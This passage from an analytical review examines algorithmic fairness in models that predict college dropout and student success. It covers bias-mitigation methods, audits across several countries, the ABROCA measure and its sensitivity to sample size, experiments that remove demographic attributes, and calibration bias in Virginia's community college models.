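Gándara and colleagues then tested four methods of reducing the gaps, two that alter the data before training and two that alter the training itself. They left out corrections applied after scoring, which they expected to be less effective and more controversial.

**Reweighting** gives some students more weight than others during training. The weight for each combination of group and outcome is the share of students who would have that combination if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it. Suppose 70% of all students graduate but only 56% of one group does. Each graduate from that group then counts as 0.70 ÷ 0.56, or 1.25 students, and each non-graduate as 0.30 ÷ 0.44, or 0.68. In the weighted data, all groups graduate at the same rate.

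This made little difference to the random forest but worked better with logistic regression and the support vector machine. Gándara and colleagues infer that a shortage of successful Black and Hispanic students in the training data is not a key source of the bias. The inference is reasonable for the random forest, but the better results with the other two models weaken it as a general claim.

**The disparate impact remover** edits the predictors and leaves the outcomes unchanged. It shifts each group's values toward a common distribution, so that a student at the 80th percentile of her own group's grades gets about the same adjusted grade as a student at the 80th percentile of another group. Students keep their rank within each group, but the grade no longer indicates which group they belong to. In the survey data, the method also weakened the link between race and predictors such as native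 language and family composition.

Editing the predictors reduced the gaps for all the disadvantaged groups, most of all for Black students. The models wrongly predicted failure for fewer Black and Hispanic graduates. White students' advantage shrank, but Asian students kept part of theirs. The method worked better with the random forest and the decision tree than with the linear models, perhaps because it leaves more complicated boundaries between students who succeed and those who do not.

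**Exponentiated gradient reduction** builds the fairness requirement into training. The analyst chooses a fairness measure and a limit on the gap between groups. The software trains a model, measures the gap, reweights the training examples so that the errors behind the gap count more, and trains again. It repeats this until the gap is within the limit or stops shrinking. This was the most effective of the four methods. It reduced the disadvantage of Black and Hispanic students on every measure, but it eliminated none of the gaps and cut false alarms more for Hispanic students than for Black students.

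**The meta fair classifier** accepts a range of fairness measures as constraints and looks for the best classifier that satisfies them. Gándara and colleagues describe it as a second model that learns to counteract the biases in the first model's predictions. It narrowed the gaps in false alarms and misses for Black and Hispanic students but not the gaps in flag rates, and its results varied more across data splits. It also flagged many more of the White students who would fail, which reduced misses, the error that matters most when flagged students receive help.

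The first three methods lowered accuracy by at most one or two percentage points. The meta fair classifier raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, which is surprising because a constraint normally leaves a model with fewer ways to fit the data. The article's main text does not explain the gain, and a university should want an explanation before relying on the method.

In these results, reducing bias usually means lowering false alarms among Black and Hispanic graduates by flagging fewer students from those groups. As a result, some students who need a call will no longer be flagged. A university that offers tutoring to everyone on the list might prefer to keep those flags and look for the White and Asian students whom the model misses.

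The software for all four methods also accepted only two groups, so Gándara and colleagues labelled White and Asian students "privileged" and combined Black, Hispanic and multiracial students as "unprivileged". They then checked the results both for the two combined groups and for each race separately. Before any correction, the combined comparison hid that the models rated Black students more harshly than Hispanic students, most clearly in logistic regression and the support vector machine. After the disparate impact remover was applied, the combined comparison showed only a slight improvement, although Black students had gained considerably and Asian students had kept much of their advantage.

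The study is a limited guide to current systems. Its students were in tenth grade in 2002, and a degree after eight years is a different outcome from returning next term. The survey had many missing values, and the main results exclude every student with an incomplete record, though a supplementary analysis estimates the missing values instead. Averaging over 30 splits makes the results less dependent on any one split, but every split draws on the same survey respondents. Gándara and colleagues did not examine the effect of including or excluding particular predictors, so their results do not show what deleting race would do.

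### Do other institutions show the same pattern?

Gándara and colleagues cite six earlier studies of fairness in predicting college success, four of which found that models more often predicted failure for minority students who went on to succeed. One of the four, *Assessing the Fairness of Graduation Predictions* (Anderson, Boodhwani and Baker, 2019), used the records of a single institution. White students there had higher miss rates and lower false alarm rates, and Hispanic students had the reverse, as in the national survey.

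Lee and Kizilcec, in *Evaluation of Fairness Trade-offs in Predicting Student Success* (2020), built a model from a university's administrative records and checked it for statistical parity, equal opportunity (equal false alarm rates) and equally reliable predictions of success. The model showed gender and racial bias on two of these three measures. When they set separate cut-offs for different groups, closing one gap widened another, as the mathematics implies.

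The audit by McConvey and colleagues at the Ontario college has a much larger test set, 42,138 students, and covers age and gender as well as residency. The next table restates their figures, counting a flag as the positive result. The first column is not in the paper but is calculated from its published rates.

| | Did not complete on time | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 31% | 7% | 41% |
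| Women | 22% | 3% | 56% |
| Under 25 | 30% | 6% | 43% |
| 25 to 35 | 18% | 2% | 62% |
| Over 35 | 18% | 3% | 67% |

Women and older students complete more often, and the model fails to flag more of those who do not. McConvey and colleagues consider this error more insidious than a false alarm because the student never appears on an adviser's list. By that standard, the model performs worse for women than for men, and worst for students over 35.

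In these figures, as in the American survey, groups that leave less often mostly have fewer false alarms and more misses. Case 1 of the invented examples produced the same pattern with perfectly calibrated scores, so the pattern alone is not evidence of a faulty model. Exceptions are more informative, such as the Ontario students over 35, who have both more false alarms and more misses than those aged 25 to 35. The two groups leave at about the same rate, so base rates don't explain the difference, and the model is less accurate at predicting which of the older group will finish.

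These figures come from a research model that McConvey and colleagues built to resemble the college's system, and they could not check whether the two gave individual students the same predictions. In *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026) also audited a replica of a system in use at Centennial College in Canada. They compared students by gender, age and residency at three stages: the training data, the model's predictions, and the processing that follows. They report systematic misallocation. Auditing each stage separately is useful because an inequality in the final list may arise after the model scores students.

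*Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, a Japanese audit by Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues, found a problem with how well the model predicts for vulnerable students. The researchers studied 2,457 students who entered a private university in 2016 and 2017, and predicted which of them would have a first-term grade point average below 2.0, as 19% did. Japanese universities rarely record race, family income or first-generation status, so the researchers used the data available to define disadvantage. They counted a student as at-risk if at least two of four descriptions applied: male, enrolled in one low-performing department, admitted for athletic or cultural talent, or from a low-ranking high school. Of the 315 at-risk students, 42% had low grades, compared with 16% of the others.

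With logistic regression, the AUC was 0.71 for the at-risk group and 0.75 for everyone else. XGBoost gave 0.70 and 0.73. A random forest reversed the order, with 0.74 for the at-risk group and 0.67 for the rest. Yanagiura and colleagues trust the logistic regression more because the random forest's probabilities were very inaccurate for lower-risk students. Still, a university using only a random forest would have reached the opposite conclusion about which group its model ranked less accurately.

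Part of the gap may come from how the group is defined. Knowing whether a student is male or a recruited athlete helps a model distinguish students who stay from those who leave across the whole intake, but it helps much less within a group made up largely of men and athletes. A lower AUC in such a group therefore does not necessarily mean that the model learned less about its members.

The more practical finding was that logistic regression and XGBoost were miscalibrated for at-risk students with low predicted risk, more of whom had poor grades than the models predicted. Apart from their group membership, these students appeared to be at low risk, and an adviser relying on the scores would have missed some who needed help. Bird and colleagues' Virginia models similarly understated the risk of low-scoring Black students.

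Yanagiura and colleagues also tested whether more data would help. All first-year students at the university take a test of 33 skills such as teamwork, planning and stress management. The at-risk group scored slightly higher on average. Adding the test results raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.01 in both groups and that of XGBoost by 0.03 or 0.04, but barely changed the gaps between the groups. This gives universities little reason to expect that new surveys would make their predictions fairer, at least for first-term grades.

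Some audits have little data. Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Early Dropout*, started with 881 computer engineering students at a European engineering school and had usable records for 667, of whom 43% dropped out. They trained on students who enrolled from 2009 to 2013 and tested on 258 who enrolled later. They measured false alarms as the average predicted risk among students who stayed. After calibration, this average was higher for foreign students than for nationals, and for students with low admission grades than for those with high ones.

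Women made up 9% of the students and foreigners 12%. If the test set had the same mix, it contained about 23 women and 31 foreigners, and the false alarm rate for foreigners was based on about 13 people. With so few women, the results for gender were unstable. When the researchers predicted either dropout or failing several courses, the false alarm rate was higher for men before they calibrated the model and for women afterward.

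### ABROCA and the problem of small groups

Many audits in education summarize the difference between two groups with a single number called ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area. A ROC curve plots a model's false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of leavers it catches, which is 1 minus the miss rate, on the vertical axis, at every cut-off. A strict cut-off, which flags almost nobody, gives a point near the bottom left, and a loose one gives a point near the top right. The area under the curve is called the AUC.

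To calculate ABROCA, an auditor draws one curve for each group and measures the area between them:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt

Here t is the false alarm rate. ABROCA is 0 when the two groups' curves are identical. Gardner, Brooks and Baker proposed it in 2019 because comparing AUCs can hide differences that cancel out. If a model does better for group A at strict cut-offs and better for group B at loose ones, the curves cross and the two AUCs may be nearly equal. ABROCA uses the absolute difference between the curves, so it includes both gaps.

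In Case 1, the university flags everyone with low grades. The model identifies 56% of leavers in group A with a false alarm rate of 12%, and 83% of leavers in group B with a false alarm rate of 36%. If straight lines join these points to the corners of the graph, the AUCs are 0.72 and 0.74. But the curves cross, and the area between them, which ABROCA measures, is about 0.09. ABROCA therefore reflects a real difference that the AUCs do not show. The scores in Case 1 are still perfectly calibrated, so a large ABROCA does not show that a model misestimates anyone's risk.

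A small ABROCA is not much reassurance either. It compares the groups at equal false alarm rates, so, like the AUC, it does not detect a uniform shift in one group's scores. Such a shift matters because a college normally applies the same cut-off to everyone. ABROCA ignores the sign of the difference between the groups, so it does not show which group has the worse predictions. It also gives weight to cut-offs that no college would use, such as one that flags 80% of students.

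Chance can also inflate ABROCA. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two equally large groups for which a model was equally good, with a true AUC of 0.8 in both, so the correct ABROCA was 0. The median result was 0.08 with 100 students in the test set, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. Random variation creates gaps between the two groups' curves, and these gaps add up instead of canceling out because ABROCA counts negative differences as positive. The inflation was worse when one group or one outcome was rare, and dropout data often have both problems.

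An auditor therefore needs to know how large an ABROCA chance alone would produce. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, proposes a permutation test. The auditor randomly shuffles the group labels to remove any real link between group and accuracy, recalculates ABROCA, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled results that exceed the original. If only 1% do, chance is an unlikely explanation.

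Borchers then simulated how often this test would detect a real difference. With 1,000 students in the test set, split equally between two groups, it reached the usual standard of 80% only if the true AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often required well over 2,000 students. When 90% of students belonged to one group or had the same outcome, the test often missed even a difference of 0.1 with 2,000 students. Test sets in higher education rarely exceed that size, so many published findings of "no bias" may only reflect small samples.

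The four-point gap in the logistic regression on the Japanese data could also be due to chance. The standard formula for the sampling error of an AUC gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points for a comparison between 315 at-risk students and 2,138 others. Yanagiura and colleagues report much smaller standard errors, but these measure the variation among repeated splits of the same students.

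Error rates have sampling error, which is larger for smaller groups. A false alarm rate of 20% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points if it comes from 100 students who stayed, and about 2.5 points if it comes from 1,000. An audit that compares many small groups will almost always find a large gap somewhere, even if the model's true error rates are the same for all of them. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of the differences between groups are too high for this reason, and proposes a correction. The usual alternative, excluding small groups, leaves the predictions for their students unchecked.

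In *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?*, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2025) advise researchers to use large enough groups, confidence intervals and at least two measures of bias, and to estimate how large a bias is instead of declaring it present or absent. Borchers suggests pooling data from several institutions. This would help with rare groups but could mix colleges where the same characteristic means different things.

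*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) gives some reason for that concern. It applied permutation tests to models that predict whether a learner will answer the next question correctly, a different task from predicting dropout. In data from Britain's Open University, all four models predicted less accurately for women, with an ABROCA of 0.015 to 0.019, but the tests detected no gap by neighbourhood deprivation, disability or prior education. On Eedi, a learning platform, the gender gap was negligible, but predictions were less accurate for students eligible for free school meals, with an ABROCA of 0.018 to 0.023. These differences are statistically detectable but small, and Borchers proposes no general threshold for how large a gap must be before it matters to students.

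## Experiments that train the same model with and without demographic data

An audit of one model measures the gaps between groups but cannot show whether deleting race or income would close them. Researchers can test this more directly by training the model twice on the same students, with and without the demographic variables, and setting the cut-off by the same rule both times. Most who have done this with student records found that deletion changed very little, though some recent results differ.

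### A test on two student bodies at one university

*Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, 2021) used records from one of the largest public universities in the United States, which admits 86% of applicants and graduates 67% of its students. The data covered 93,457 residential undergraduates who entered between 2012 and 2018 and 24,198 students on fully online degrees who entered between 2014 and 2018. The online students were 27 on average, compared with about 20 for the residential students, and 85% of them had transferred from another institution. A student counted as a dropout if they did not return the following autumn.

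The attribute-aware models used 58 predictors, including four protected attributes: gender, first-generation status, high financial need (an expected family contribution below $5,500) and underrepresented minority status (defined as being neither Asian nor White). The attribute-blind models left out all four. Both versions kept high-school grades, test scores, programme details and first-term university results. They also kept age, although Yu and colleagues list it among the characteristics on which the law restricts discrimination.

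The researchers trained the models on earlier cohorts and tested them on students who entered in autumn 2018, 14,275 of them residential and 6,939 online. They set each cut-off so that the share of students flagged matched the share who had dropped out in the training data. The table gives the results for gradient-boosted trees, the family of methods that includes XGBoost.

| | Residential, aware | Residential, blind | Online, aware | Online, blind |
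|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.9% | 83.9% | 75.8% | 75.6% |
| Miss rate | 45.9% | 45.9% | 32.7% | 32.9% |
| False alarm rate | 10.9% | 10.9% | 17.6% | 17.7% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. For online students, logistic regression was slightly more accurate without demographic data (75.4%) than with it (75.2%).

Accuracy is a poor measure of the residential models' performance. The published rates imply that about 15% of the residential test cohort left, so predicting that every student would return would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than either model. The miss and false alarm rates are more informative, and they also did not change when demographic data was removed.

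Yu and colleagues then compared groups on three measures: accuracy, the share of leavers flagged and the share of stayers not flagged. The residential models had gaps between groups for all four attributes on all three measures, and the gaps were especially clear in the share of leavers flagged. At this university, the blind models, trained without those attributes, had much the same gaps as the aware ones.

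### How much change could the test have missed?

A result of "no significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no change, but they may also be compatible with a small change, or with a large one if there are few students. Given the sizes of the test cohorts, the margin of error for overall accuracy is less than one percentage point for residential students and about 1.4 points for online students, so the experiment rules out a large effect on accuracy at this university.

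The evidence on gaps between groups is less precise. Only about 2,100 residential students in the test cohort left the university. If the cohort had the same mix of groups as the full sample, the gap between the shares of minority and other leavers who were flagged had a margin of error of about four percentage points. Yu and colleagues concluded that removing demographic data had not changed the gaps because the error bars for the two models overlapped heavily. But both models scored the same students, so much of the uncertainty is shared, which comparing error bars ignores. A paired test, which looks only at students whose flag changed, could have detected smaller shifts.

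Removing all four attributes together also doesn't show the effect of removing each one alone. If removing gender widened a gap and removing financial need narrowed it, the combined test could show no change.

### Small movements in the risk ranking

In a second, more sensitive comparison, Yu and colleagues ranked the test students by predicted risk under each model and counted how many places each student moved when the model included the protected attributes. In the table, "up" means toward higher risk, and the group with the lower dropout rate comes first in each pair.

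| | Dropout rates | Average move in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Online: women / men | 40.7% / 49.5% | up 50.5 / down 88.4 |
| Online: low / high financial need | 40.5% / 45.8% | up 104.5 / down 60.0 |
| Online: first-generation / other students | 43.7% / 44.1% | up 18.6 / down 13.9 |
| Online: White or Asian / minority students | 42.4% / 46.6% | up 0.5 / down 0.9 |
| Residential: women / men | 14.0% / 15.6% | up 15.9 / down 15.1 |
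| Residential: low / high financial need | 12.8% / 17.0% | up 6.8 / down 7.0 |
| Residential: other / first-generation students | 13.5% / 17.9% | up 27.2 / down 62.1 |
| Residential: White or Asian / minority students | 13.7% / 16.8% | up 13.0 / down 22.8 |

In every pair, the group with the lower dropout rate moved up the risk list. The difference was statistically significant in every pair except White or Asian students versus minority students among online students.

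High-need students leave more often, yet the model lowered its estimate of their risk when it was given financial need. One likely reason is that grades and other predictors already marked these students as high-risk and somewhat overstated that risk. In the earlier regression, the group effect c would then be negative. Case 2 of the invented examples and the Virginia models without race had the opposite pattern.

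The average rise of 104 places is only 1.5% of the online list, and the average fall of 62 places is 0.4% of the residential list. Few students would cross the cut-off because of moves that small, which is why the error rates stayed the same. Individual students often moved further than the average, since the published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of roughly 200 places within each group. Some students near the cut-off therefore probably gained or lost a flag, even though the totals hardly changed.

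Yu and colleagues read the pattern as a slight improvement in fairness, because including the attributes narrowed the differences in risk scores between groups. They also report that the effect was larger where the groups' dropout rates differed more, but their figures fit this only loosely. Among residential students, the dropout rates of those with high and low need differed by 4.2 points, one of the two widest gaps, yet this comparison showed the smallest effect.

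If flagged students receive tutoring, moving high-need students down the list makes them less likely to get it. That would be justified if the new ranking were more accurate, but the overall error rates gave no evidence that it was.

### Why the four attributes made so little difference

The result appears to conflict with decades of research linking students' backgrounds to their success at college, and Yu and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that the four attributes do not predict dropout well. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted dropout from the attributes and every combination of them. Its adjusted McFadden's R² was 0.006 for both residential and online students, on a scale where 0 means the model fits no better than giving every student the same probability and 1 means it fits perfectly.

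The value can be this small even when groups drop out at visibly different rates. Among residential students in the test set, 17.9% of first-generation students dropped out, compared with 13.5% of the others. Knowing that a student is first-generation therefore shifts the estimated risk by only a few percentage points, and more than 80% of both groups return.

The second explanation was that the other predictors already contained the demographic information. To test it, Yu and colleagues used the blind models' predictors to predict each of the four attributes. Only gender was plausibly encoded in them, with an R² of 0.159 for online students and 0.187 for residential students, so the test gives little reason to think that the predictors acted as proxies for minority status, first-generation status or financial need.

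The first explanation also limits how far the finding applies. Yu and colleagues suggest that the attributes might contribute more where existing inequalities are larger. Their models also used a full term of university grades. An early-warning system that scores students on arrival, like the one in Ontario, doesn't have those grades, so demographic variables may have more influence on its predictions.

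Deho, Joksimovic and colleagues (2023), in *Should Learning Analytics Models Include Sensitive Attributes?*, reached a similar result with three years of dropout data from one programme at a large Australian university. Removing protected attributes only marginally changed predictive performance and fairness. They concluded that removing an attribute matters when it is correlated with the outcome and is also an important predictor in the model.

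Correlation alone is not enough, as case 1 of the invented examples showed. A university can check both conditions in its own data before it decides.

### Does accuracy survive elsewhere?

Several later experiments also found that accuracy hardly depends on demographic variables when a model has good academic records. *Investigating Demographic Features and their Connection to Performance, Predictions, and Fairness* (Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2024) compared models on four public datasets, two of them from schools. One of the other two covered 12,411 engineering students in Colombia. A linear model that predicted a later exam score from only their high-school exam results had a typical error of 14.47 points, and adding demographic variables reduced it to 14.35. The other dataset came from Britain's Open University, and the models predicted which of the students who finished a course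 would pass it. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false positives, was the same with and without demographic variables, at 0.87 for logistic regression and 0.91 for XGBoost.

The reasons differed between the two datasets. Demographic variables alone predicted passing at the Open University no better than guessing, much as the four attributes barely predicted dropout in the American study. In the Colombian data, demographic variables alone cut the typical error from 23.1 points to about 20.5, but the earlier exam results made nearly all of that information redundant.

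Gándara and colleagues describe another comparison, from 2021, in which excluding sensitive attributes changed accuracy by less than 1%. McConvey and colleagues cite research by Perdomo and others on Wisconsin public schools, where models based on community characteristics, without race or gender, matched models of individual pupils. However, community characteristics can be proxies for race.

Public datasets may also understate how much the demographic data in a university's own records could add to predictions. *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions*, an earlier paper on prediction accuracy, notes that anonymization often makes demographic variables less informative, for example by grouping their values into broad bands. The Open University data give age only in bands.

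Removing demographic variables did reduce accuracy in a dataset with few academic predictors. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, predicted first-year grades for 20,798 American law students from race, gender, undergraduate grades and law school admission test scores. Without race and gender, the mean squared error rose from 0.50 to 0.59 for a random forest and from 0.72 to 0.75 for a linear regression. The two remaining predictors could not replace the missing information.

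In *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts*, Pan and Zhang trained five types of model with and without gender and race. They used information from the start of ninth grade, taken from a national survey of American pupils who were in that grade in 2009. Of the 17,332 pupils in their sample, 2,714 had dropped out of high school at some point. Removing gender and race changed the AUC by less than 0.01 for four of the five models. It improved the fifth, logistic regression, raising the AUC from 0.71 to 0.74. That model identified 60% of dropouts instead of 49%, while its false alarm rate rose from 22% to 25%.

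An extra predictor would not normally make a regression trained on almost 14,000 pupils that much worse. The cause may be the synthetic dropouts that Pan and Zhang added to the training data because real ones were rare. They made these by blending the records of real pupils, which works poorly for categories such as race. But the two tree-based models were also trained with synthetic dropouts and hardly changed, so this is only a possible explanation.

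Two models can be equally accurate and still give the same student different predictions. Cohausz and colleagues took fitted linear models that included demographic variables, deleted those terms and recalculated the predictions without retraining. In the Open University data, the predicted outcome changed for 33% of students, which shows that a model can rely on demographic variables that do not improve its accuracy. The figure probably overstates the change a university would see if it retrained the model without those variables, because the other predictors could then adjust.

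Accuracy barely changes whether demographic attributes are included or removed, so it cannot determine which is better, and researchers draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. Yu and colleagues prefer to include the attributes because doing so does not reduce accuracy and slightly narrows the differences in scores. Cohausz and colleagues prefer to remove them because a model will otherwise use them, and *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* recommends keeping them to check fairness rather than to make predictions.

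### Experiments in which deletion changed the gaps

Kim and Kim report the clearest contrary result on group differences. They predicted students' results on an Open University social science course with and without a variable recording whether a student had declared a disability. Removing the variable eliminated most of the inequality measured by ABROCA, the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which fell from 0.102 to 0.022. The AUC fell by no more than 0.01 for any of the four types of model they tried.

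This result calls for caution because disabled students were a small minority, and chance inflates ABROCA when one group is rare. Kim and Kim give a single value for each version, with no margin of error. The size of the fall is also hard to explain. ABROCA does not detect a uniform shift in one group's scores, so the disability variable could cause a gap of 0.10 only if the model used other predictors quite differently for disabled students. A flexible model can do this, especially if it overfits a small group, but random variation is another possible explanation.

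Kim and Kim consider removing demographic variables insufficient, because the remaining predictors can act as proxies for them. In the law school data, removing race and gender roughly halved the distance between the groups' predicted grades, from 1.03 to 0.47 on their measure, but the difference was still considerable. In mathematics grades at two Portuguese schools, removing gender left the distance almost unchanged, at 0.74 compared with 0.73.

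Cohausz and colleagues measured statistical parity by dividing the lowest group's rate of predicted good outcomes by the highest group's, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. Deleting the demographic data changed the average ratio across demographic variables by at most 0.03 in three of the four datasets. In the fourth, which covers 480 school pupils, mostly from Kuwait and Jordan, the average rose from 0.33 to 0.54 with logistic regression and from 0.42 to 0.59 with XGBoost, so the gap narrowed but remained wide. The ratio does not measure false alarms or misses.

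In the Portuguese data, removing demographic variables slightly widened one difference. With XGBoost, the ratio between pupils with different journey times to school fell from 0.87 to 0.80. Cohausz and colleagues suggest that a demographic variable can correct for its own influence on another predictor. Suppose one group logs in to a course website less often because of poor internet access at home, but passes just as often as others. A model that includes group membership can allow for this, but one without it will treat the low activity as a sign of risk. The dataset had only 1,044 records, so the change might also be due to chance.

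Pan and Zhang found that deleting demographic data helped with one attribute and hurt with another. They used a test called differential algorithmic functioning, adapted from methods for finding biased exam questions. It checks whether a model flags pupils from different groups at different rates when they are alike in mathematics achievement, school engagement and socioeconomic status. They applied it at cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.90.

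With race and gender included, the neural network showed no detectable gender bias at any cut-off, but it showed a difference between Black and White pupils at cut-offs below about 0.51, and between Asian and White pupils from 0.35 to 0.80. Without the two variables, the racial differences almost disappeared, but a gender difference appeared between about 0.48 and 0.63, a range that includes the usual cut-off of 0.5. The logistic regression showed racial and gender bias at every cut-off when the variables were included. Removing them nearly eliminated the racial bias and reduced the gender bias.

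The test measures whether a model treats similar pupils of different races differently. A model without race has less scope to do that, which explains much of the improvement on race. The improvement does not show that the errors became more equal. If Black pupils really did drop out more often than other pupils with the same three characteristics, a model that correctly flagged more of them would fail the test. The test also shows only whether a difference is statistically detectable, not how large it is.

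Removing a demographic variable can substantially change the error rates for different groups even when overall performance stays the same. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) found this in health care, using models that predict whether patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction. Removing race from a logistic regression left the AUC at about 0.66, but the false positive rate fell from 65% to 56% for Black patients and rose from 35% to 39% for White patients. This reduced the gap from 30 percentage points to 17. The gap also narrowed in the three other types of model.

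The change may not have helped Black patients, since giving a group fewer positive predictions usually means missing more of its true positives. This result comes from patients, and Yu and colleagues found no comparable shift in predictions of student dropout. A university that tests removing demographic variables on its own records should still compare false alarm and miss rates for each group, because AUC can stay stable while those rates change.

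## Virginia's community colleges: adding race reduced bias in one model and not in another

Bird and colleagues added race to two models built from the same Virginia records, which reduced bias in one but not the other. They focused on whether Black and White students with the same score had the same chance of success. This matters most near the cut-off, where a small change in a student's score decides whether an adviser calls. Their 2023 working paper gives the detailed figures. In the 2025 journal version, they report some of the figures differently but still conclude that both models would direct too little help to Black students near the cut-off.

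### Two models that leave out race

The course model predicts whether a student will earn at least a C, using 287 predictors and 5,168,903 records. The degree model predicts whether a student will complete a degree or a credit-bearing certificate within six years, using 294 predictors and data on 385,800 students. Many students whom a college wants to score have attended for only one or two terms, so Bird and colleagues cut off each past student's record at a random point to match the mix of short and long records among students enrolled in 2019.

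The base versions of both models leave out race, but the course model includes age, and the degree model includes age, gender and parents' education. The experiment therefore tests only the removal of race. Neither model uses postcodes, but nine of the ten most important predictors in the course model, and seven of the ten in the degree model, had significantly different averages for Black and White students.

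The groups' outcomes also differed. White students completed 79.8% of their courses successfully and Black students 69.4%. In the degree data, 39.2% of White students and 22.4% of Black students finished within six years.

### Swapping students at the cut-off

A model has calibration bias if students with the same score succeed at different rates depending on their group. Bird and colleagues give the example of students who all have a 20% predicted chance of success. If 10% of the Black students and 30% of the White students succeed, the model overestimates the Black students' chances and underestimates the White students' chances. A college that helps the lowest-scoring students would then pass over some Black students who are at greater risk than White students it helps.

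To express the bias as a number of students, Bird and colleagues ran a simulation:

1. Choose a cut-off, such as the lowest tenth of predicted scores, and select every Black and White student below it.
2. Compare the actual success rates of the selected Black students and the selected White students.
3. If the Black students succeeded less often, add the lowest-scoring Black student not yet selected and remove the highest-scoring White student.
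4. Repeat the second and third steps until the two success rates are equal.
5. Compare the number of students selected from each group before and after the swaps.

In the course model, 53.8% of the White students in the riskiest 30% succeeded, compared with 47.2% of the Black students. When the college selected only the riskiest tenth, the swaps increased the number of Black students selected by 23.3%, from 14.1% to 17.3% of all Black students, and reduced the number of White students selected by 14%. At every cut-off up to the 70th percentile, the number of Black students selected rose by between 23.3% and 25.4%.

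In the degree model, only 4.1% of White students and 3.4% of Black students in the riskiest 30% succeeded. The measured bias depended heavily on the cut-off. The swaps increased the number of Black students selected by 4.4% when the college selected the bottom half, and by nearly four times that percentage when it selected the bottom tenth.

In the journal version, this last ratio is more than five. The journal version also reports the reverse pattern for the course model, with more bias in the bottom half than in the bottom tenth, whereas the working paper found little variation. The direction of the bias is therefore more certain than its size at any cut-off.

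A college can use the swaps to check a model on past students, which takes only the scores, the outcomes and each student's race. It cannot use them to correct its list, because they require knowing who will eventually succeed.

### Why error rates suggest the opposite

The next table shows error rates for the same two models, treating a flag as the positive result. The cut-offs are again the average success rates in the training data. The false alarm rates are calculated from the other published rates because the paper doesn't report them.

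| | Did not succeed | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course model, White | 20% | 14% | 48% | 49% |
| Course model, Black | 31% | 21% | 40% | 56% |
| Degree model, White | 61% | 20% | 16% | 87% |
| Degree model, Black | 78% | 36% | 9% | 90% |

Among students who would complete a degree, the model wrongly flagged 36% of Black students and 20% of White students. Among those who would not, it missed a smaller share of Black students than White students. An auditor who looked only at these rates would conclude that the model is too pessimistic about Black students, as Gándara and colleagues did from similar figures in their national audit.

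Both findings can be true because the false alarm rate covers every student in a group who would succeed, including those far from the cut-off, while calibration compares students with the same score. A group with more low scores has more false alarms even when every score is accurate, as in case 1 of the invented examples. The Virginia course model gave Black students lower scores on average, which produced more false alarms, but those scores still overestimated how often the students would succeed.

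Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. They argue that fairness depends on whether a decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard at the margin, whereas error rates mostly reflect how risk is distributed within each group. They also show that equal false alarm rates can result from deliberately making predictions worse. Using data on criminal defendants in Florida, they merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave them all the same average score. The false alarm rate for Black defendants fell as the predictions got worse, but it matched the rate for White defendants only when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, close to guessing.

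In Virginia, correcting either the calibration bias or the gap in false alarm rates would worsen the other. Removing the calibration bias would mean flagging more Black students, and some of the additional students would have passed, so the Black false alarm rate would rise above 21%. Equalizing the false alarm rates would mean flagging fewer Black students, although those near the cut-off already fail more often than White students with the same score.

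If a college offers tutoring to a fixed number of students, calibration near the cut-off is a more useful guide than false alarm rates, because it shows whether the next place should go to someone else. False alarm rates still matter if being flagged discourages students.

### A weakness in the swap

Bird and colleagues took their method from a study of health care, but stopped the swaps at a different point. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial score that selected patients for extra care. They replaced the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses, and repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally sick. At the cut-off for automatic selection, this raised the share of Black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

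Two people can be compared by their number of illnesses, but a student either passes or fails, so comparing one pair of students would mostly measure luck. Bird and colleagues instead compared the average success rates of everyone selected. That average includes students far below the cut-off, so it has the same weakness as the error rates.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example of police searches. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband on 75% of the White drivers and 50% of the Black drivers they search. The success rates differ even though the officers apply the same standard to both groups.

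The same thing can happen with students. Suppose a college selects for help every student with a predicted chance of passing of 40% or less, and every prediction is exactly right for both groups. Group A has 100 students with a 20% chance and 300 with a 40% chance. Group B has 300 with a 20% chance and 100 with a 40% chance. Selected students then pass 35% of the time in group A and 25% of the time in group B, so the simulation starts replacing selected students from group A with students from group B. If the next students in group B have a 60% chance, each swap replaces someone with a 40% chance of passing with someone who needs help less. The averages become equal after about 117 swaps. In the simulation, an unbiased model would therefore select 29% more students from group B, even though the original model had no calibration bias.

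Black students in Virginia had lower scores on average, so this effect could exaggerate the bias Bird and colleagues measured. Their charts of actual success within narrow bands of scores are a more direct test. In the course model, White students succeeded more often than Black students in nearly every band. This is strong evidence that the calibration bias is real, even if the 23.3% figure is too high.

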